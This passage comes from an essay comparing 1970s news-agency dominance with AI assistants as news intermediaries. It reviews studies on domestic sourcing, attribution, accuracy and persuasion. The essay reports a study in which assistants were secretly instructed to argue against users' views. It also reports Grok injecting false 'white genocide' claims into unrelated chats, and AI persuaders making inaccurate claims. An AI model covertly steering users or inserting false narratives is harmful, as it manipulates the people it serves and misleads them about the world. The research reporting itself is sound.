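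When the assistant does search, the model turns the person's question into one or more queries and sends them to an index, a stored and ranked copy of a large part of the web. Assistants often use an existing search engine's index and so share its geographic bias, as Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Web search in Latin America*. Search rankings favour sites that already have many links and visitors, and more than 78 per cent of the world's internet domains are registered in the United States and Europe. A newspaper in Port-au-Prince may be in the index but never rank high enough for the model to receive it.

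The model then uses only some of the pages that come back. The company can influence this choice by favouring sites it trusts, avoiding pages behind a paywall or, in some cases, drawing on publishers it has paid. Outsiders mostly learn about such preferences when they change. Search Engine Land (2026), a trade publication, tracked visits that AI platforms sent to a group of websites. Visits from ChatGPT fell from 448,412 to 213,345 in a single month in late 2025, while those from other platforms held steady. The publication attributed the drop to a change in the model, and the total had recovered by December. It also reported that many sites had lost half their ChatGPT visitors when the model began to favour Wikipedia and Reddit.

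### Local news in nine Latin American countries

Researchers have most carefully tested the sources behind assistants' answers in Latin America, where Reyes Matta once counted the big four's share of foreign news. Kerche and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied what happens to a person's sources when they move from a search engine to an assistant. They took 1,901 events from 29 April to 29 May 2025 from GDELT, a database that sorts the world's news coverage into events. They included both the most and the least reported events in each of nine countries: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, El Salvador, Haiti, Mexico, Peru and Venezuela.

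The researchers used a language model to turn each headline into a question someone might type, such as where exactly a truck robbery on the Mexico–Puebla highway took place. They put the questions to Google, Bing and Yahoo and to four models with web search: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity's Sonar. The events happened after the models' training data ended, so the models had to search to answer properly. The researchers also varied who seemed to be asking. A "local" user was in the country and wrote in its language, while a "tourist" was in the country and wrote in English. A "diaspora" user wrote in the local language from the United States, and a "foreigner" wrote in English from the United States. They sent 49,207 requests in total, kept only the news outlets from the results, and assigned each outlet a country.

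When local users asked about their own country in their own language, search engines returned an average of 41.3 per cent domestic news across the nine countries, so most of the outlets were foreign. All four AI models returned less domestic news than the search engines, by between 3.6 percentage points (GPT-4o mini) and 11.6 (Perplexity). GPT-4o mini's shortfall was not statistically significant when compared with Google alone, which had the lowest domestic share of the three search engines.

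Results were mixed for the other kinds of user. Grok 3 gave diaspora users 2.1 points more domestic news than the average search engine, and GPT-4o mini gave tourists 5.9 points more, but Grok 3 gave tourists 7.6 points less. Most of these gaps were smaller than the differences between countries. Only in Brazil and Argentina was more than half the news domestic on every system, and the domestic share generally rose with the number of websites registered under a country's own domain. As with Wu's finding that trade predicts coverage, it is hard to attribute the pattern to the intermediary alone.

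The 41.3 per cent figure probably makes the results look more foreign than they would be for purely local questions. Of the 1,901 events, 771 involved more than one country. One of the researchers removed events that did not belong to the country they were filed under, but the published examples still include Hamas releasing a hostage, filed under Brazil, and weekend entertainment in the Quad Cities of Iowa and Illinois, filed under Mexico. A Mexican newspaper would not be expected to be the main source on entertainment in the Quad Cities. This bias matters less for the comparison between search engines and models, because they all received the same questions.

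### Measuring the variety of outlets

The researchers also measured how varied the outlets were, whatever their nationality. They used the overlap between answers, because counting the outlets in each answer would not show whether a system cited the same ten every time. The overlap between two answers is the number of outlets they share, divided by the product of the number of outlets in each. This equals the chance that an outlet picked at random from the first answer is the same as one picked at random from the second. The effective number of outlets is one divided by the average overlap across all pairs of answers.

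Suppose three answers cite outlets {A, B}, {A, B} and {A, C}. The first two share two outlets, which gives 2/(2 × 2) = 1/2. Each of them shares only A with the third, which gives 1/4 for each pair. The average of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 is 1/3, so the effective number of outlets is 3, the same as the actual number. If a fourth answer also cited {A, B}, there would still be three outlets, but the effective number would fall to about 2.7 because more of the answers would cite the same pair.

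The table gives the effective number for some conditions. "One country" compares answers about the same country, and "across countries" compares answers about all the countries.

| System | Local user, one country | Local user, across countries | Diaspora user, across countries | Foreigner, one country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 24.3 | 76.5 | 79.8 | 79.9 |
| Bing | 53.6 | 156.2 | 128.3 | 87.1 |
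| Yahoo | 44.9 | 142.5 | 115.1 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1 | 33.9 | 29.5 | 11.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.2 | 127.6 | 91.2 | 32.7 |
| Grok 3 | 42.3 | 147.5 | 148.8 | 44.6 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18.4 | 46.9 | 44.2 | 34.7 |

In English, the models clearly did worse than the search engines. On questions about a single country, every model drew on a narrower set of outlets than every search engine, and GPT-4o mini's answers to foreigners overlapped as much as if they had come from about a dozen outlets. In Spanish, Portuguese and French, the results were mixed. GPT-4o mini and Perplexity were narrower than all three engines. Grok 3 was more varied than Google throughout, but it beat all three engines only for diaspora users across countries. Kerche and colleagues write that Grok 3 returned more outlets than search engines in local languages, but their figures do not quite support so general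 a claim. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also more varied than Google for local users. Someone in Bogotá who switched from Google to Grok 3 in 2025 would therefore have drawn on a wider range of outlets than before.

But fewer of those outlets would have been Colombian. For local users, Grok 3 had 9.5 points less domestic news than the average search engine, the second-largest shortfall of the four. The reformers of the 1970s mostly wanted a fair share of local outlets, which is a separate goal from having a variety of outlets.

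The comparison between systems also has limits. The researchers could see every page the other models retrieved, but only the pages GPT-4o mini cited, which may have made its range of sources look narrower than it was. Claude 3.5 Haiku was available in only five of the nine countries. More importantly, the companies have since replaced all four models. Even in 2025 these were mostly small, cheap versions, and the researchers reached them through programming interfaces rather than the apps people use. A newer model that runs more searches for each question might draw on more outlets, or it might return to the same ones more often. The questions and method are public, so repeating the test on current models would be cheap.

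### What reaches the reader

A search engine lists its sources, while an assistant combines them into one text. The assistant has to leave out most of what the sources contain, and where they disagree, it may adopt one account without mentioning the others. Readers may also not learn where that account came from, whereas newspapers printed a credit line with agency stories.

Bridgman and Owen asked AI assistants about 140 specific Canadian articles from February 2026, with web search switched on. The answers linked to at least one Canadian news site in 52 per cent of cases, but named a Canadian source in the text in only 28 per cent. Gemini named one in 2 per cent of its answers and ChatGPT in 54 per cent. When the researchers directly asked for sources, the assistants named one in between 74 per cent (Grok) and 97 per cent (Claude) of answers, so the companies could make naming sources the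 default. The researchers judged that many answers, from 54 per cent of ChatGPT's to 81 per cent of Gemini's, covered enough of the original reporting that readers would have little need to visit the article. Paywalls made hardly any difference, mostly because a free version of the same story existed elsewhere.

That assessment relied partly on a language model, and the researchers' main AI tool throughout was Claude, one of the assistants under test, though they checked its work. The 52 per cent is also not comparable with the domestic share in Latin America, because an answer linking to one Canadian newspaper and nine American ones would count towards the 52 per cent but have a domestic source share of only 10 per cent.

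Links matter only if people follow them. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a survey chapter by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, reports that 4 per cent of people across 27 countries say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. The figure is 19 per cent for search engines and 17 per cent for social media. The gap partly reflects low use, since only 9 per cent of people in those countries use chatbots for news. Taken at face value, the figures mean that more than four in ten of those users always or often click through, though the institute warns that people tend to overstate such habits.

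The largest test of accuracy is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in 2025 by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, were the most common and affected 31 per cent of answers, while 20 per cent had major errors of accuracy, including outdated facts. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

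The judges worked for organisations that compete with assistants for attention, which may have made them strict. The study also had no comparison group, so it does not show whether people would have been better informed by a search engine or a tabloid. Companies have since updated all four assistants. None of the participating broadcasters was in Africa or Latin America. However, the finding that assistants get sourcing wrong more often than facts is consistent with the Canadian results.

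### How an assistant becomes the default

People use assistants mostly because they are easy to use. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a survey for the Reuters Institute in which 64 per cent of respondents gave faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, while only 21 per cent said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. This favours whichever assistant is easiest to reach, and companies have found several ways to make their own assistants easier to reach.

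Google puts AI Overviews, short written summaries, above its ordinary search results. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they appear on nearly four in ten searches in the United States and that 95 per cent of ChatGPT users also use Google. In Simon's survey, 57 per cent of people had seen or used an AI-generated answer in a search engine in the previous week, while 51 per cent in a smaller group of countries had used a standalone assistant such as ChatGPT. Many people therefore get answers from AI without choosing to. Google withholds AI Overviews from some searches about breaking news and shows links to news reports instead.

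Google also installs Gemini on Android phones, and Microsoft builds its assistant, Copilot, into Windows. Preinstallation probably helps. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that 17 per cent of American adults use Copilot, nearly three times the share who use Claude, whose maker has no operating system. But ChatGPT, whose maker has none either, led with 44 per cent, so a company can become the default by arriving early with a product that people like.

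Meta has put its assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger, and competition authorities have questioned the terms it sets for rival assistants on WhatsApp. Fourteen per cent of American adults use Meta AI, but access through these apps may matter more in the Global South than that figure suggests. In much of Africa, Latin America and South Asia, people open WhatsApp more than any other app, and some mobile plans cover it but little else on the internet.

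Free versions matter most where incomes are low. OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying ones, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report from December 2026 citing Bloomberg. So roughly eleven in twelve users pay nothing. They usually get less capable models or tighter limits than subscribers, and AI platforms have begun to put advertisements in answers.

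Once people are in the habit of using chatbots, they compare less. Among those who use chatbots for news, 24 per cent told the Reuters Institute that they do so because a chatbot is the first place they go for most things. For these people, the chatbot is close to being a default intermediary. They are a minority of chatbot news users, but the number of such users is growing quickly.

### Who uses them, and which ones

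Estimates of market share differ widely because they count different things. *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 81 per cent of website and app sessions across six assistants in September 2026, and that no rival reached 10 per cent. Yet three months earlier, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was losing ground to Gemini. Its share is unlikely to have risen that much in a summer. The larger figure counts sessions rather than people, which gives heavy users more weight, and it leaves out Meta AI and the answers inside search engines. In the Pew Research Center survey, where each person could name several assistants, ChatGPT also had under half, with 38 per cent of all the uses named, although it is by far the most popular assistant in the country surveyed.

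Estimates of total use have similar problems. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts unique visitors to all generative AI websites at 655 million a month, up 57 per cent in a year. OpenAI counts nearly twice as many weekly users for ChatGPT alone, but its figure includes people who use the app.

On any of these measures, a few American companies dominate outside China. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* reports that the sites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini account for essentially all web traffic to chatbots in the countries of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, because almost everyone who visits another chatbot also visits one of these. It estimates that users of the three sites rose from 18 to 28 per cent of the population between January 2025 and January 2026, and from 36 to 63 per cent in Singapore. These counts are a poor guide to China, where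 the leading American assistants are not officially available and people use domestic ones such as Doubao and DeepSeek. DeepSeek also has users abroad, and Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) estimated that people in Africa used it two to four times as much as people in other regions.

People in richer countries still use AI more, and the gap is growing. In early 2026, 27.5 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 15.4 per cent in the Global South, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). Half a year earlier the figures were 24.7 and 14.1 per cent, so the gap widened from 10.6 to 12.1 points. Microsoft estimates these shares from data its own products send back, adjusted for other systems, and the estimates are probably weakest where few people own a computer. But the Global South has far more people, so its users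 matter a great deal to AI companies. Latin America alone provides 14 per cent of the world's traffic to AI platforms.

News is a small part of what people learn from AI assistants. In a 2026 survey of 48 countries, which the University of Oxford describes as covering almost 100,000 people, 10 per cent used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent in 2025. Only 1 per cent called chatbots their main source of news. The growth came mostly from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. According to Press Gazette (2026), use for news doubled in Greece, to 12 per cent, and in South Korea, to 14 per cent. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that it did not rise in the United States, France or Germany, and that Britain had the lowest figure, 4 per cent. Use of chatbots for news is growing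 faster in many of the regions whose governments once complained about the news agencies than in the countries where most of those agencies were based.

People learn about the world from more than news, though. In Simon's survey, 38 per cent had used generative AI to get information in the previous week, up from 11 per cent in 2024. They researched topics, asked for facts and sought advice. Someone who asks why electricity is expensive in Ghana, or whether a neighbouring country is safe to visit, may not think of the question as news, but answering it involves selecting sources in the same way.

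### Whether narrower sources mean narrower knowledge

The tests show that in 2025 several assistants drew on fewer domestic outlets than search engines did, and often on a less varied set. They do not show that people know less as a result, or see their own country more from a foreign perspective. That seems plausible to me, but it depends on several assumptions with much weaker evidence.

Much depends on whether assistants replace people's other sources or add to them. People who already follow the news closely are the most likely to use chatbots for it. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18 per cent do so, compared with 7 per cent of those who get news once a day. For these keen followers, an assistant may be one more source among many. But Simon reports that people who use AI for information say they use news sites less, and search engines less still. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger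 Than You Think* found no fall in searches in its traffic data, so people may be misjudging their own habits.

An outlet's nationality is also only a rough guide to what is in its reports. Kerche and colleagues classify websites by country, so a Lima newspaper that reprints an AFP dispatch counts as Peruvian. Their domestic share is therefore not comparable with Reyes Matta's 80 per cent, which was based on who supplied each story. The share of locally gathered news may be lower than 41.3 per cent on search engines and lower still on assistants. Where a government controls the press, a foreign newspaper or one that exiles run abroad may tell people more about their own country than domestic outlets do.

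Hardly anyone has measured what readers learn, and the same was true in the 1970s. A useful study would follow the same people as they start to rely on an assistant, and test what they know about events at home and in neighbouring countries. The results might even favour assistants, since a third of the people who use chatbots for news do so partly to translate it into their preferred language, something no wire service offered its readers.

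Assistants could also narrow what people know gradually, in a way that surveys of readers would not detect at first. If fewer people visit domestic news sites, those sites lose advertising and subscriptions and can pay fewer reporters. Research in the United States has linked the decline of local political coverage to lower political knowledge and participation. If a newspaper in San Salvador closes its investigations desk, there is less for assistants, search engines and rival newspapers to find.

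## Where the comparison between news agencies and AI assistants holds and where it breaks

The ministers in New Delhi objected that a handful of foreign suppliers decided what people should know. Written out so that it could apply to news agencies or to AI assistants, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A few companies supply most of what people learn about the wider world.
2. People in poorer countries lack good substitutes.
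3. The companies' selection follows the interests and outlook of their home markets.
4. That selection shapes what people believe.
5. Competition will not correct it.
6. So governments or international bodies are justified in intervening.

The ministers never set out the argument this way, and some of them would have added claims about culture or trade. Each step depends on the others, so the analogy can fail at any one of them, even if the two industries look alike at the rest. Concentration does little harm if readers have other sources, and a slanted selection does little harm if it doesn't change what readers believe.

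### A mining strike in Peru, in 1978 and in 2026

In this invented example, workers at a copper mine in the southern highlands of Peru strike over pay, and nearby farmers block the road because the mine is using up their water.

Suppose that in 1978 an American news agency's correspondent in Lima calls the union and the ministry and sends 400 words to New York. Traders are among the agency's customers, so an editor there moves copper prices to the top and cuts the paragraph about water. The story returns to Lima by teleprinter in Spanish, where a newspaper editor can print it, rewrite it, add a local reporter's notes or discard it. (A real editor would have had less freedom, since Peru's military government had taken over the main Lima dailies in 1974.) The reader sees a short article about pay and copper prices, credited to the agency.

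In 2026 a reader in Lima asks an AI assistant, in Spanish, why the miners are on strike. The search returns two Lima newspapers, one of them reprinting an agency dispatch, an international business site and the mining company's press release. A radio station near the mine has interviewed farmers, but its website ranks too low to appear. The assistant answers in four sentences about pay and lost production, with links she does not open. Then she asks what people who live near the mine think. The assistant searches again, finds the radio station and adds a paragraph about water.

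The 1978 reader and the 2026 reader start with much the same account, without the paragraph about water. In 1978 a person in New York cut it and could have explained why, whereas in 2026 a ranking left it out, probably without anyone deciding to omit it. The 2026 reader could ask the assistant again, but only because she suspected that the villagers had a view.

The share of her sources that would be Peruvian depends on the service. When Kerche and colleagues posed as local users in Peru, Google's share of domestic news differed from that of the other search engines by more than 20 percentage points, and GPT-4o mini returned more Peruvian news than Google did.

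### Selling to editors and answering the public

A news agency could reach the public in Lima only through editors, who compared several wires, knew something about their readers and could refuse what they were sent. This protection was imperfect, because editors often used that power to discard good news about neighbouring countries. Still, a mistake or slant had to get past someone who might recognise it, whereas an assistant's answer goes straight to a person who asked because they didn't know.

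Direct supply also takes away a tool that governments could use to correct foreign misreporting or to hide news such as a strike. National agencies, many of them state-owned, used to filter the wires, but a government has no similar way to filter ChatGPT's answers to someone in Lima, short of blocking the service.

Credit lines also let a reader who distrusted UPI discount its stories, whereas an AI answer that merges five sources gives her no single name to discount. Luis Jiménez of Eurovision News, part of the European Broadcasting Union, complains in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles invisible to audiences. His employer has a commercial interest in those bylines, but the tests showing how rarely assistants name their sources support his complaint. Readers may be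 unable to trace news text even when it becomes more varied, and *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) reports both effects together.

Every client of an agency's Latin American service received the same dispatch, so Schramm could compare the wire with what newspapers printed, and a minister could complain about a text that other people had also read. An assistant's answer varies with the user's language and location, and often with earlier conversations. This can make the answer more useful, but a person who gets a poor account of a strike cannot know whether others got the same one. Researchers have to send thousands of test questions to find a pattern.

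### How many suppliers, and what else people can use

News agencies and AI assistants both have few leading suppliers, but the barriers to entry differ. An agency's main asset was its network of people in many cities, which nobody could copy, because having yesterday's dispatches did not help a rival produce tomorrow's. A language model is a file, and some developers publish theirs. Three academics could therefore build their own assistant for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The assistant ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and offered web search, voice and a phone app to more than 3,000 people. But the academics had to pay people to use it. Anyone who copies a model still has to win users from ChatGPT and depends on someone else for the next version.

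Several suppliers may also add less variety than their number suggests. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared the news outlets that five AI systems cite with the outlets people visit, country by country. A shared tendency to cite popular outlets would by itself have produced a correlation of about 0.26 between the systems' rankings of outlets, where 1 means an identical order, but the median was 0.65. A second assistant is therefore less like a second newsroom than one might hope, although people who consult several systems do see a wider range of outlets.

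Citations were also more concentrated than visits. Carragher measures this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is high when a few shares are large. For the median country, the index was 1.23 times as high for Grok's citations as for web traffic, and 2.08 times as high for Gemini's. The questions were in English and weighted towards the United States, and any system that cites only a few pages per answer will look concentrated to some extent.

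Critics of the old global news flows assumed that the important suppliers belonged to one political camp. The Soviet agency TASS was large, but most national agencies preferred Western copy. Chinese AI assistants and models compete with Western ones more seriously than TASS did, including in Africa. That gives poorer countries some bargaining power, but they would still depend on foreign suppliers, and the reformers wanted self-reliance.

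The analogy is weakest on the availability of other sources. *Contesting Freedom of Information* (Cong, 2022) reports that in the 1970s, sending a message from New Delhi to London cost much less than sending it to Kabul, so neighbouring countries paid extra to inform each other directly. The internet has largely removed that obstacle for people who have access to it. A reader in Lima who doubts an AI assistant's answer can open a local newspaper's website in seconds, and very few people yet rely on chatbots as their main source of news.

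Supporters of the analogy have two replies. First, search engines, the nearest substitute, have a similar lean, since most of the outlets they returned to local users in Latin America were foreign. Second, the other substitutes may weaken as assistants grow. Carragher cites an estimate that people click about one in twenty of the links in AI answers, far fewer than in ordinary search, which means less income for the newspapers the reader in Lima would fall back on. This second reply is still a forecast, and it is more convincing for places with one or two struggling newspapers than for Brazil.

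### Whose outlook the selection follows

Agencies earned most of their money in rich countries and chose stories that customers there wanted. AI companies also earn much of their money there, but an assistant has no editors in New York deciding what matters about Peru. Any bias towards the home market must come from the text the model learned from, the search index or the rules the company writes.

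McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *Insidious by Design*, looked for such a lean from South Africa. They gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot 112 prompts in all, most of which asked for the rest of a story about a named person. Nompilo Tshuma, a character who shared a researcher's name, woke up in a poor area and was sustained by her family's sacrifices. Schalk, a character with an Afrikaner man's name, had a plan, a bursary and an engineering society to join. When asked about development, the assistants left out explanations of the world economy from the global South. McKenna and Tshuma call their study exploratory, and they gave each prompt to each assistant only once. Someone could object that the stories were plausible because black South Africans are poorer on average than white ones. McKenna and Tshuma answer that plausibility is the problem, because a system that always produces the most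 likely story repeats the existing hierarchy to everyone who asks.

The evidence on language complicates this. Carragher also analysed real users' questions, 40 per cent of them not in English. When people asked in their own country's language, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with a similar audience. Russia and China account for most of the effect. The systems cited Russian state media 5.3 times as often when asked in Russian as when asked in English, and Chinese state media 2.5 times as often when asked in Chinese. As with Chinese state media in the training text, the systems seem to cite whatever is plentiful in a language, which is mostly Western material in English and often official material in Russian.

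A news agency's bias came from its staff and customers, while an AI assistant's bias depends partly on who publishes most in a language. Poor countries whose languages have little text online are at a disadvantage no matter which country the assistant comes from.

### Whether the selection changes beliefs

Researchers in the 1970s hardly tested whether news agency copy changed what readers believed. There is now much better evidence for chatbots, and it shows a large effect on beliefs in one setting and a tiny one in another.

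In the first setting, people set out to have an argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rate it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Compared with that group, members of the public shifted their partners' ratings by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3, and AI models by about 13. In a separate test with real money, canvassers raised donations to Save the Children by about 7 pence out of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised them by about 21 pence.

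The AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, so its strength probably lies in volume. Ordinary conversations with it contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 for the slowed version. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell which partners had made things up. Among people whom the researchers reached again five to ten months later, its persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

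Velez and colleagues tested covert persuasion in everyday use, since few people ask an assistant for a fourteen-minute argument. They gave 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota their own assistant and four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistants had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. Another group used an unmodified assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

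The researchers converted the results into votes on a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, although a more sensitive three-question scale showed a slight effect. Much of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The assistant raised it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When it did come up, it took up a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded than those who had fewer.

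The experiment reduces the reason to fear that a company could quietly turn its users against a government or a policy. We can learn less from it about the reformers' main worry, which was that people never heard of some events and got only one side's account of others. Neither experiment tested omission. The covert assistant kept waiting for an opening, but someone who asks about the strike has already raised the subject, and a narrow set of sources affects every answer about it. She probably has no settled opinion about the mine either, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over humans was somewhat larger among people who knew less about an issue. Velez and colleagues suggest that an assistant drawing on biased sources could have larger effects than theirs did.

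These are reasons to run the experiment, but they don't show what it would find. Both teams recruited participants in rich countries, Britain and the United States. A test for the Global South could randomly assign people in Peru to an assistant that favours domestic outlets or one that doesn't, then compare what the two groups know afterwards.

### What competition can correct

The cartel suppressed competition between news agencies for decades, and afterwards the cost of a worldwide network kept newcomers out. AI companies compete hard, and a person can switch assistants with almost no expense or effort, which a newspaper with an annual agency contract could not do. If people disliked foreign sources, a company that offered more local ones should gain users.

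There is some evidence for this discipline. Users in the covert group rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they trusted it as much as other users trusted theirs. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and drew ridicule. This is the closest an American supplier has come so far to imposing a false story about a country in the Global South, and it was easy to catch because it was so crude.

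However, competition can only correct faults that users notice. People cannot judge an account of something they know nothing about, a paradox that also made news hard to sell. A reader in Lima will not leave an assistant for omitting a radio station she has never heard of. Most people say they use AI because it is quick and easy, so companies have more reason to compete on speed than on the range of their sources.

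An AI company also gains little by sending readers to the newspapers it relies on, since its rivals can use the same reporting. Carragher estimates that if all visits from search engines followed the citations in Google's AI Overviews, concentration of ownership would rise by about 26 per cent in the median country. Nobody has shown that visits do follow citations, but if they did, it's hard to see why competing companies would prevent that rise.

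### The best case for a continuing colonial pattern

Several writers think a list of separate steps leaves out the structure that links them. Cong, a legal scholar, argues that the reformers' lasting insight was about ownership. Masmoudi, the Tunisian minister, had complained that people in the Global South were becoming mere consumers of information that others sold them as a commodity.

Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, compare the data used for AI to the raw materials that colonies once exported. Companies gather text and personal data in Africa, pay Kenyan contractors low wages to review disturbing material for training, and then sell the finished product back. This closely resembles the "round flow" that Mowlana described in news. Effoduh and Mudeyi add that the rules also come from outside, since African states had little say in the OECD's AI principles or the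 European Union's AI Act. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe a cycle in which weak education and infrastructure and little access to decision-making keep countries dependent.

This argument does not depend on assistants changing anyone's views. Even if every answer about Peru were accurate, Peruvians would have no control over a service they had come to rely on, and much of the income would go abroad. The argument also explains why better answers might not satisfy the critics. Indira Gandhi told the New Delhi ministers, "We want to hear Africans on events in Africa." An American assistant would not meet that demand even if it summarised Ghanaian politics well.

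Colonial history cannot be the only cause of dependence, since Canada and Norway also depended on the big news agencies and most of Europe now depends on American assistants. Effoduh and Mudeyi acknowledge the growth of AI hubs in Lagos, Nairobi and Bangalore, but argue that these still work within standards set elsewhere. Cong reports that critics on the left say the language of decolonisation can serve local elites, while liberal critics say it excuses censorship and protectionism.

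Some of these writers want to revive NWICO by name. In 2015 an IPS opinion article, *New World Information Order, Internet and the Global South*, urged developing countries, led by the BRICS (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), to reread the MacBride report for the internet age. Tricontinental's *Can the Global South Build a New World Information and Communication Order?* (2023) reprints a "Shanghai Consensus" that hundreds of editors and journalists adopted in China. The consensus calls for a twenty-first-century NWICO and accuses a few Western companies of using AI and other digital technologies to block dissenting voices. It does not similarly criticize Chinese companies or China's own controls on the press. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports that campaign groups asked a UN meeting in July 2026 for "a South-led AI paradigm", without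 adopting the old name.

### The best case for wider access

Writers who emphasise the benefits of AI assistants compare them with what people had before. Readers in 1978 knew what an editor chose to print, while a reader in 2026 can ask follow-up questions, request other sources and have an article from Kabul translated, at any hour and for free. Before assistants existed, *Contradictions in the democratization of international communication* (Winseck, 1997) had already found that access to basic communications had increased significantly, though gaps persisted and new inequalities were appearing.

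Wider access could also help people to speak. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap, skilled persuasion might let small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. But they think it might equally favour whoever can afford the best systems, or the companies that decide what their models argue for. In the Taipei Times (2025), writers from the Global South describe AI as a possible route to sovereignty and shared prosperity, but also as a possible new tool of colonisation. South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, expects both transformative benefits and risks in *AI and the Global South* (2026).

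The critics and the optimists disagree less than it seems, because they are mostly talking about two different rights that the MacBride Commission distinguished, the right to be informed and the right to inform. Assistants have plausibly done a lot to help people become informed, even with their errors and foreign sources, but much less to help people inform others. The farmers near the mine can learn about copper markets more easily than in 1978, but they reach the reader in Lima only if a search finds the radio station that interviewed them.

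### Whether intervention follows

Even if every step of the argument about the market is true, the conclusion also requires that whoever intervenes would improve the selection. American publishers doubted this in the 1970s, with good reason given who was calling for intervention.

Intervention would be technically easier now. Changing what agencies sent out meant hiring different people and overruling editors, while a company can change which sites its assistant prefers for a whole country at once. Outsiders can also check the result by asking the same questions before and after the change. But this would also make it easier for a government to control the answers. If Peru required assistants to take half their sources on Peruvian affairs from domestic outlets, and its press were independent, the radio station might appear in the answer about the strike. Under the military government of 1978,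 the same rule would have filled the answer with government-run newspapers.

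## International declarations without enforcement

No government can order a foreign company to change the sources behind its AI assistant, except by threatening to shut the service out. The reformers of the 1970s had the same difficulty with the news agencies, and one of their first remedies was to get the world's governments to agree on principles for the media. They sought this agreement at UNESCO. A convention adopted by UNESCO's General Conference binds the states that ratify it. A recommendation binds nobody, although members are supposed to put it before their own authorities and report on what they have done. The main texts in the dispute over news were all declarations or ordinary resolutions, which do not create even that duty. They could work only if governments and news agencies chose to follow them.

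### The clause that made states responsible

The Mass Media Declaration began in 1972, when UNESCO's members adopted a Soviet proposal for a text on how the media should be used to strengthen peace and combat war propaganda and racism. By the 1976 Nairobi conference, the draft included an Article XII, quoted by Wolfe, that would have made states responsible for what "all mass media under their jurisdiction" did abroad.

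Under international law, a state is normally responsible for what its own officials do, and for what private people do only in special cases, such as when it directed them. Article XII would have made the US government responsible for an AP dispatch. Revolutions in Communication's *Global Media development 1940s–1970s* (2025) mentions that the Soviet government might then have lodged a formal complaint at the UN about a story in the *Washington Post*. A government that has to answer for a newspaper has a reason to control it. The clause would have imposed no new burden on the Soviet government, because its media already belonged to the state.

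Western fears also had some basis in how governments treated reporters. In July 1977 the authorities in the Central African Empire arrested Michael Goldsmith of AP as a supposed spy, beat him severely and held him for a month. Wolfe notes that international law offered little help in such cases because a government could justify expelling a journalist on grounds of national security or public order.

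Diplomats took two years to remove the clause, including three weeks of hard bargaining in Paris in autumn 1978, and they also softened much of the language around it. The table draws mainly on the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *UNESCO and Freedom of Information* (1979), a hearing record in which American officials explained to Congress what they had changed in the declaration and in related resolutions at UNESCO and the UN.

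| Subject | Earlier wording | Wording adopted in late 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the media | The "use" of the mass media to strengthen peace | The "contribution" of the mass media to strengthening peace |
| Responsibility of states | States answer for their media's activities abroad | No such clause |
| Dependence of poorer countries | Change "the situation of dependence" | Attain "relationships of interdependence and cooperation" |
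| The new order | A new international order in information | "A new, more just and more effective" order, based on "free circulation" |

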